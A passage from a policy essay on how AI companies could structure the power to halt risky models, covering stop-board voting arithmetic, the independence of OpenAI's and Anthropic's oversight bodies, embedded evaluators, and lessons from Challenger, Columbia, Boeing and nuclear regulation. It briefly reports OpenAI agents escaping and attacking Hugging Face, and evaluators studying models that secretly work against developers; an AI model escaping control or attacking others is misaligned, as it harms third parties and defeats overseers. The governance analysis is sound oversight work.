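In 1983 the US National Research Council advised federal agencies to keep the assessment of a risk distinct from decisions about what to do, because wanting a particular decision can distort the assessment. It did not recommend separate staffs, which might have communicated badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate staffs, and proposes a risk monitoring team whose only job is to estimate the probability of each bad outcome at every decision point. The team would meet weekly with the safety teams to share information.

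An AI company could keep its specialists among the researchers and give the stop authority a small team to combine their findings. Some work would be done twice, partly by design. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (The Indian Express). After resigning, he argued that AI companies need "layers of redundancy", like nuclear plants and busy airports (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

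### How many objections should stop a model

Suppose Tarn Labs replaces its advisory board with five experts who have a binding vote. Each spots an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and objects to a safe one with probability 0.1, and they judge independently. All five miss an unsafe model with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so if one objection is enough to stop a model, the board stops about 99% of unsafe models. All five approve a safe model with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the board also stops about 41% of safe ones.

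If a stop requires two objections, the board lets through models that draw exactly one. These make up 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 7.7% of unsafe models, which lowers the share of unsafe models stopped to 91%. They make up 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 33% of safe models, which lowers the share of safe models stopped from 41% to 8%. If a stop requires three objections, the board also lets through models that draw exactly two, which make up 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 23% of unsafe models and 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 7% of safe ones.

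The best rule depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe, a needless stop costs 1 and a missed unsafe model costs *M*. The expected cost per model is then

0.05 × (share of unsafe models missed) × *M* + 0.95 × (share of safe models stopped).

If *M* is 99, the one-objection rule has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.0102 × 99 + 0.95 × 0.4095 = 0.05 + 0.39 = 0.44. The two-objection rule has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.0870 × 99 + 0.95 × 0.0815 = 0.43 + 0.08 = 0.51.

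| Objections needed | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped | Expected cost if a miss costs 99 | Expected cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Two | 91% | 8% | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Three | 68% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.33 |

Stopping after a single objection minimizes expected harm if a missed stop is more than about 81 times as harmful as a needless one. Requiring two objections minimizes it if a missed stop is between about 6 and 81 times as harmful.

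A company would struggle to keep the one-objection rule even when it is the cheapest. About eight of every nine stops would be needless, and executives who noticed this would press members not to object. The rule also becomes much stricter as a board grows. Most of the AI ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had 10 to 20 members. Under this rule, a board of 20 members like those at Tarn Labs would stop 88% of safe models.

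The figures 0.6 and 0.1 are invented, but a company could estimate its own. It could give members a mix of new cases and old ones with known outcomes, and count how often they object.

### When members make the same mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each member is right more often than wrong and judges independently of the others. Members who rely on the same report or briefing do not judge independently.

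Suppose the five members at Tarn Labs all read the same summary, and for a third of unsafe models the summary leaves out the warning, so nobody objects. When the warning is there, each member spots it with probability 0.9. Each member still catches 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of unsafe models, but the board can no longer stop more than 67% of them under any voting rule or with any number of members. Under the one-objection rule, the other four members now add 7 percentage points to what one member would catch alone, down from 39.

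The shared summary also changes which rule is best. When the warning is in the summary, nearly everyone objects, so a lone objection is usually a false alarm. If a miss counts as a loss of 99, requiring three objections now gives a loss of 1.69 per model, compared with 2.04 when only one is required. Tarn Labs might conclude that it should ignore lone objectors.

Giving one member the raw results would work better. If that member catches 60% of the cases that the summary hides, a one-objection rule stops 87% of unsafe models and its loss falls to 1.05, again the lowest of any rule. Under a three-objection rule, that member's objection would not stop the model, because the other four would vote to proceed. A lone objection deserves more weight when the objector has seen evidence that the others have not.

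Discussion does not reliably bring out such evidence. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for a student post, giving each member only some of the facts. The groups talked mostly about facts that everyone had, and usually failed to choose the candidate favoured by the full set of facts. Members of a stop authority can guard against this by writing down their votes and reasons before they meet. Schuett and colleagues also advise boards to combine several sources of information and check them against each other. They support this advice with argument and examples, but did not test how different boards perform.

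### Majorities, absences and short halts

In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a simple majority of the board could make decisions that are less risky and easy to reverse, such as approving a new evaluation technique. The board would need a supermajority to let a model past a decision point or to resume training after a pause, but the proposal does not specify how large it should be.

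If a board of five needs a two-thirds majority to proceed, four members must vote in favor, so two objections stop the model. With independent members like those at Tarn Labs, that rule would stop 91% of unsafe models. If the board needed four votes to stop a model, it would stop only 34% of them. A company that advertises a supermajority rule should therefore state whether the supermajority is needed to proceed or to stop.

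Absences can change the result too. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. Suppose one of the five members at Tarn Labs is ill. If two-thirds of all members must approve, all four remaining members have to agree, so one objection stops the model. If two-thirds of those present is enough, three approvals suffice, so stopping the model still takes two objections. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or too many members present could bias a board towards inaction. The default outcome determines whether inaction stops a model.

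Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, not every halt would need a vote. The US president or any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, and the president might learn before the staff did that a rival state was alarmed by the project. The proposal cites Toyota's factories, where any production-line worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line.

A board can use the same idea in its voting rule. Suppose that at Tarn Labs one objection leads only to a short delay and another test, while two objections stop the model. The test catches 80% of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the members judge independently, the board misses the 1% of unsafe models that draw no objection and a fifth of the 7.7% that draw only one, or about 2.6% in all. Suppose also that a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a delay as 0.1. If a miss counts as 99, the expected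 loss is 0.13 from misses, 0.08 from needless stops and 0.03 from delays. The total is 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the best simple rule. If a miss counts as 20, the total is 0.13, compared with 0.16.

If the test exposed less than about a quarter of unsafe models, stopping on one objection would again lead to a smaller loss when a miss counts as a loss of 99. A board that cannot order a good test therefore has more reason to let one member stop a model outright.

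Members must also be able to meet in time. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, though it can move faster in an imminent emergency. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board could not respond adequately to an emergency if it could hold special meetings only at the company's request. Any member who objects should be able to call a meeting, and the model should stay on hold until the board has voted.

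## Protecting the decision from commercial interests

A board member who objects to a launch may be delaying a product worth billions of dollars. Some of that money may belong to the executives who chose the board and to other board members. Even a good voting rule does little to help a member who expects to lose their seat for voting against the launch.

### Six ways to put pressure on a board

Companies often call a body independent without saying in what respect. Independence is easier to check when split into six questions: who appoints the members, who can dismiss them, who pays them, who holds shares, who controls what they see, and who sets the timetable. A body may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

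Executives who appoint the members can pick people who seldom object, and then never need to pressure them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the outsiders who evaluate them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The power to dismiss members works mainly because they anticipate its use, since a member whose term ends soon can guess that refusing approval might lose them their seat.

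Money can influence a single reviewer or a whole company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which a nonprofit then controlled. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that the money would have become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit business. A condition like that adds financial pressure to every later discussion of how much control the nonprofit should keep.

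An executive who owns shares in the company can lose money personally if a delay lowers the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Dario Amodei with about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, so a one-dollar fall in the share price costs him about $245 million on paper. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That reduces what they would keep, but they still have a reason to want more money to give away.

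A company that controls access can decline a review. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Reviewers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. A company that sets the timetable can, without threatening anyone, leave a careful member no time to read the evidence.

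NASA has long treated these as separate problems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it requires the people who check software that astronauts' lives depend on to have their own engineers, managers and budget.

### What OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, did not have a seat on the board.

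Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also held stakes in OpenAI and expected to sell part of those stakes in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

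The directors could remove a chief executive but couldn't make staff work for his successor. The staff's threat to leave was credible because they could move together to a company that had the money and computers to carry on the same work. If the board had held out, it might have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff.

The episode is less informative about stopping a model. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also explained very little to the staff. Employees would probably accept a month's delay to one model far more readily than the loss of a leader they liked, especially if they could read the reasons. A board therefore needs the power to stop a launch without firing the chief executive, or it will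 have to win a similar dispute every time it wants to stop one.

### OpenAI's safety committee and its two boards

Altman had rejoined OpenAI's board by May 2024, when it created the Safety and Security Committee. He was one of the four directors who led the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. He could therefore propose a launch as chief executive, help write the committee's advice on it, and then consider that advice as a director. OpenAI left him out when it made the committee independent that September.

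The committee's legal position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI split into a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities' assets, could have objected to the split but agreed not to in return for a set of terms.

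The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, so the company's directors cannot abolish it. The committee can halt a release, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must also give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

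When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is unusually strict, since directors of a public benefit corporation must ordinarily balance shareholders' interests against the mission.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority. The company must also supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between them about what those needs are.

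Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates, accepts that these terms matter but doubts that the Foundation is using them. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the deal a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. By September 2026, the campaign had found no sign that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had not published the contract that contains the approval right, explained which decisions count as "safety and security", or disclosed whether the committee knew of the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

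The campaign's other main complaint is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In July OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, as reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). They joined both boards, and the companies they run are significant OpenAI customers. The overlap may do little harm in law, because directors on either board must put the mission first on safety matters. In practice, a director who has spent months helping to plan a product will find it harder to vote against it. The terms require directors who serve on both boards to have yearly training on these duties, but the company's compliance chief helps to provide it.

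OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have two directors, Kolter and one other, who served only on the Foundation's board. Delaware set a matching requirement, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September, Not For Private Gain found no second director who met it. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board that month, would meet the requirement if he stays off the company's board.

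The terms also leave the Foundation owning about a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion in September. If a stop cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned to spend on grants and other work in a year. Directors may not weigh the shareholders' loss, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more for humanity, and oppose the stop for that reason.

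OpenAI's best answer comes from Kolter, who told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. This is stronger evidence than anything public about Anthropic's directors or trustees, but it doesn't show whether a third request would hold if Altman refused it, because he had apparently never refused one.

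Other evidence is less reassuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". KPBS (2025), a Californian broadcaster, reports that OpenAI did not reply when the news site CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

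Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is separate from the board. It has places for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. More recent appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so executives do not decide who stays.

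The trustees act together through one special share, known as Class T, which lets them elect and remove directors. It pays nothing and they cannot sell it, so they neither gain nor lose through it when the company's value changes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of seats they could fill grew in stages, tied to time and funding. By July 2026, directors chosen by the trust held a majority.

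Those directors have no rule like OpenAI's. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes that form as letting a board pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside the public's. A director the trust elects may therefore still count lost revenue as a reason to release a model.

The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share listing describes a second centre of power. Founder LLC, a company run by the seven co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined, including the public.

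According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

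If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei because they believed he was about to release a dangerous model, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They could replace their own three directors with people who shared their alarm, but they would need a fourth vote. If the founders' three directors supported Amodei, the deciding vote would belong to a seventh director whom the trust could not replace alone, so the trust's majority depends on that director's agreement.

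Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company" due to the trust's power over the board. The exemption allows a founder to help vet the trust's own nominee.

It is also unclear how easily others could change the trust. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) complains that the trust's governing agreement is not public and that few people understand the shareholders' powers to override it. The prospectus also provides for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors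 would then still have to follow the company's public benefit rules, but nobody outside the company would choose them for that purpose.

Anthropic's defence is that somebody has to hold the votes, and that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that the prospectus warns investors to expect decisions that may hurt the share price. The defence has some merit. If ordinary shareholders controlled half the board, some directors might have lost their seats over a six-week delay in training. But the arrangement shields the founders from the trustees as well as from investors, so although it works well against investor pressure, it works badly if the founders all make the same mistake.

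Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's listing makes that cost more visible, because investors can now reprice the company within minutes of hearing about a delay, and employees who hold shares can see the price change.

### Evaluators with a desk but no power to stop

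In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic permanently, with the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would follow a model's development from inside the company, whereas earlier reviewers had tested a finished model or read a report about it.

Anthropic acted first and has given six people from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. This is a considerable concession because, according to CNA, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers published.

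The same report describes two lower levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Nonprofits would use their own money, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so a harsh report could put far more at risk for Accenture than its fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

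OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the critic thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

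None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and thezvi adds that they lack access to the company's internal messaging. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the dismissed safety researchers, also called the terms a retreat. OpenAI replies that it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled standards yet. It plans another assessment with Transluce in early 2027 that will have broader access.

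Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, an arrangement it compares to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison counts against the company because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He says six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

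Rosenbacke and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that evaluators with a desk and a right to publish lack the protections and powers of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps known in advance, and can finally take action such as freezing a product. The paper therefore classes these evaluators as auditors, whose findings arrive after the training run.

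The point about timing is overstated in METR's case, because its staff can watch work in progress and warn of problems before it ends. The point about power still holds, because if Anthropic's executives continued despite a warning, METR could only tell the public, and the model might be in use by then.

Evaluators may also learn more because they cannot stop a project. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. An engineer might say less to someone who could halt the project. A company could address this by having evaluators investigate and a separate office decide on stops.

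### A supervisor that all the companies pay for

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to add the missing parts by contract. Every participating company would pay into one fund run by an independent body. The supervisor's team would work inside each company and take concerns first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the final power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss that person.

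Starting without a law has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

A shared fund weakens a company's threat to stop paying but doesn't remove it. Suppose Tarn Labs and four other companies each pay $20 million a year towards a supervisor that costs $100 million. If Tarn leaves after a stop, the supervisor loses a fifth of its income and can probably continue. But if the companies pay in proportion to revenue and Tarn earns half of their combined revenue, the supervisor loses half its income. A reserve covering a year or two of costs would help, but it wouldn't protect against something all five companies want, such as a lenient supervisor. To protect against that, somebody other than the companies must choose the people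 who run the fund.

The paper concedes that its contract would be weakest when it was most needed, because a company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, which would bind companies that need them, but the paper says lasting control will probably require a law. It also proposes delaying the power to stop until a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to join don't fall behind. This removes one reason to refuse but gives each company a reason to wait for others to sign.

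Other objections concern the supervisor. The few people able to do the work have often come from an AI company or may hope to join one, so the paper proposes fixed terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and a company. A mistaken stop could be very expensive, so the paper also proposes short emergency stops and a fast appeal for companies. Small developers would find the fixed costs harder to bear. Once a model's weights are public, there is no single company for a supervisor to work inside.

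The UN panel has listed a related option in which governments license private supervisors and companies buy oversight from them. This would bring in state authority, but if each company picks its own supervisor, the most lenient may win the most customers.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos propose a different kind of outside body, modelled on Meta's Oversight Board. They are members of that board, so they have an interest in its reputation. Their July 2026 article calls for funding that a company cannot take back and for members to serve fixed, staggered terms, with early removal only for cause. The body would control its own membership and publish reasons for its decisions, and the company would have to respond publicly even to advice it was free to reject.

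Irrevocable funding is better protection than yearly payments into a pool, because the company cannot later withhold the money. Meta's Oversight Board has also influenced Meta in practice. It has issued more than 200 binding decisions, and by the board's count Meta has adopted about 75% of its roughly 300 recommendations at least in part. But restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, and the company can usually correct a mistake later. No comparable body has yet told a company to shelve a product its revenue depends on.

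### What bank supervision and the 737 MAX suggest

Two older systems failed even though they had more formal authority than any embedded evaluator has: Swiss bank supervision by FINMA, and the US arrangement under which Boeing employees certified parts of the company's aircraft for the regulator.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Main financial tie to the company | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
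| LTBT | The trustees | None through its share | Not directly; it can change some directors and refuse some Risk Reports |
| SSC | The Foundation's board | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company | Yes, for releases |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, which Anthropic selected | None reported; nonprofits use their own funding | No |
| Proposed supervisor | An independent body | Shared fund | Yes, for three listed steps |
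| FINMA | The Swiss government | Levy on all supervised firms | Yes, up to withdrawing a bank's licence |
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Salaries from Boeing | In form, by withholding approval |

FINMA does well on nearly every part of independence. It carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, according to its own report on the bank's collapse. These identified 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of them of high or critical risk. Yet FINMA never used its strongest powers, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities had to arrange a takeover by UBS over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that it needed more tools, including the power to impose fines.

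FINMA probably held back partly because closing a bank of that size could have started the panic it wanted to prevent. It is hard for a regulator to use a power that does so much damage. An AI supervisor could act more readily if it were able to hold a single training run or release, since that would not close the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require the supervisor to record each decision not to act, so that someone could later ask why 113 serious findings had not been enough.

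Boeing's case is closer to what AI companies do now. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing choose and pay the employees who approved much of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. A congressional committee later disclosed a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

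The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft at any time, but it relied on people whose careers depended on Boeing to tell it when to refuse. An AI company director who hears about a model only from the staff launching it is in the same position. In 2020 Congress let manufacturers' employees keep doing certification work for the FAA but changed the terms. The FAA now approves each of these employees at large manufacturers, they may speak to it directly, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. An AI company's board could adopt the same three rules for its own testers without a law requiring it.

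## Hearing and recording dissent

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, they were told that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The company says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

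The two employees reached the right people, but the answer they got was about the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough. A dissent procedure should make it hard to go ahead until someone has answered the objection itself.

These employees disagreed with a judgement. If the executives had ignored an OpenAI rule requiring a certain level of monitoring, the employees would have been reporting a breach. An investigator can determine whether a breach occurred by comparing what people did with the rule. To decide whether a safeguard is good enough, someone has to weigh uncertain evidence, preferably before the launch. Whistleblower laws and company hotlines deal mainly with breaches, so a tester who thinks a compliant launch is a mistake may have nowhere to take the objection.

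### The engineers' objections to Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol heard that the launch site would be below freezing overnight. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas got past a seal. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

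According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F in a teleconference the evening before the launch. Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected strongly. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

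Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

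Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the company tried to prove that they would fail, and could not. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he had no figures. Mulloy's side also had a reasonable point, because gas had got past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which made the link with cold look weak.

But the people at the meeting had compared only flights with damaged seals. When the commission included the undamaged ones, it found seal damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on only three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. If the managers had treated the engineers' doubt as a reason to wait, someone with the flight records could have worked this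 out in an hour or two.

The managers at Marshall did not pass the objection up. Late that night Mulloy and his superior phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings because they considered the matter settled at their own level. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was still arguing for a delay, and the managers told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. Aldrich, the launch director and the NASA official above them did not learn before the launch that Thiokol had objected. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

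Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, so the company briefly had something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection themselves, which the commission attributed to pressure from Marshall and a wish to please a major customer. A right to object is therefore weak if the objector's boss can withdraw the objection. The people who decide should still see a withdrawn objection, along with the reason it was withdrawn and how many specialists still hold it.

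After two hours of argument, asking a whole conference call whether anyone disagrees also encourages silence. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. If the Marshall manager had asked Boisjoly by name, Boisjoly would have had to say yes or no.

The same reversal happened in 2003. On 16 January a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Managers wanted to know why the images were necessary, which the engineers could hardly show without them. The board concluded that the engineers were required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers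 should have had to show that it was safe.

One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's posters urging staff to speak up about safety. He never sent it. He saw no accepted way to go over his managers' heads, and told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

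### What NASA and the nuclear regulator do now

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and funds them from outside the projects they check.

NASA's project rules also let staff who disagree with a decision either support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take them to the next level of management. The dissenter hears the outcome and can appeal up to the head of NASA. The agency tries to settle a dispute before the step in question, but the procedure does not guarantee a pause. A project manager may proceed "at risk" in the meantime after informing the next level up.

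In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch, and both men recorded their objections in the launch papers. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, but this time the person accepting the risk knew who objected and why.

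The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. An employee who is asked to sign off a draft can file a "non-concurrence", and the responsible manager has to respond in writing before the document becomes final. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which describes the agency's view, the employee's own view and what could happen if nothing changes. A panel of usually three people then examines the case, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. Allegations of misconduct go to an inspector general instead.

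Letting the objector propose a panel member is worth copying, because it prevents a manager from filling the panel with allies, but the NRC's process is too slow to be a good model for AI companies. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant ran throughout. If an AI company took 14 months to answer an objection, it might already have replaced the model.

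### Stop-work rights and why people stay silent

Workers on many building sites, oil rigs and chemical plants can halt a job without having to argue the case first. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required companies to give this right to everyone on a facility who sees an imminent danger. Others must obey at once, and the company may not punish whoever called the halt. Work resumes when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the company must document that decision.

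The rules followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. Workers there already had the right to stop unsafe work, but nobody stopped the job in time. One reason is that the crew misread a pressure test and so believed the work was safe. Fear may also have mattered. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported that, in a survey a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of the crew members questioned thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

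Office workers hold back too. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, though the small sample makes that figure only a rough guide. They most often feared that others would see them in a bad light, and many thought that speaking up would make no difference. In 1992 and 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board asked a much larger number of federal employees about reporting wrongdoing. Both times, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

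These are self-reports, and AI researchers may be more willing to speak up because they can usually find another job. But even a small change in willingness matters when several people know about a problem. Suppose ten employees at Tarn Labs have noticed the same flaw. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each has a 20% chance, that rises to about 89%. The real figures will be lower if each employee assumes that somebody else has already reported it.

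Protection from punishment helps only employees who are afraid to object, while those who expect to be ignored need to see that objections get proper answers and sometimes change a decision. A company could tell its staff every quarter how many objections it received, how many it answered on time and how many decisions changed. If hundreds of testers file no objections in a year of hurried launches, the directors should suspect that people are keeping quiet.

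### A procedure for an AI company

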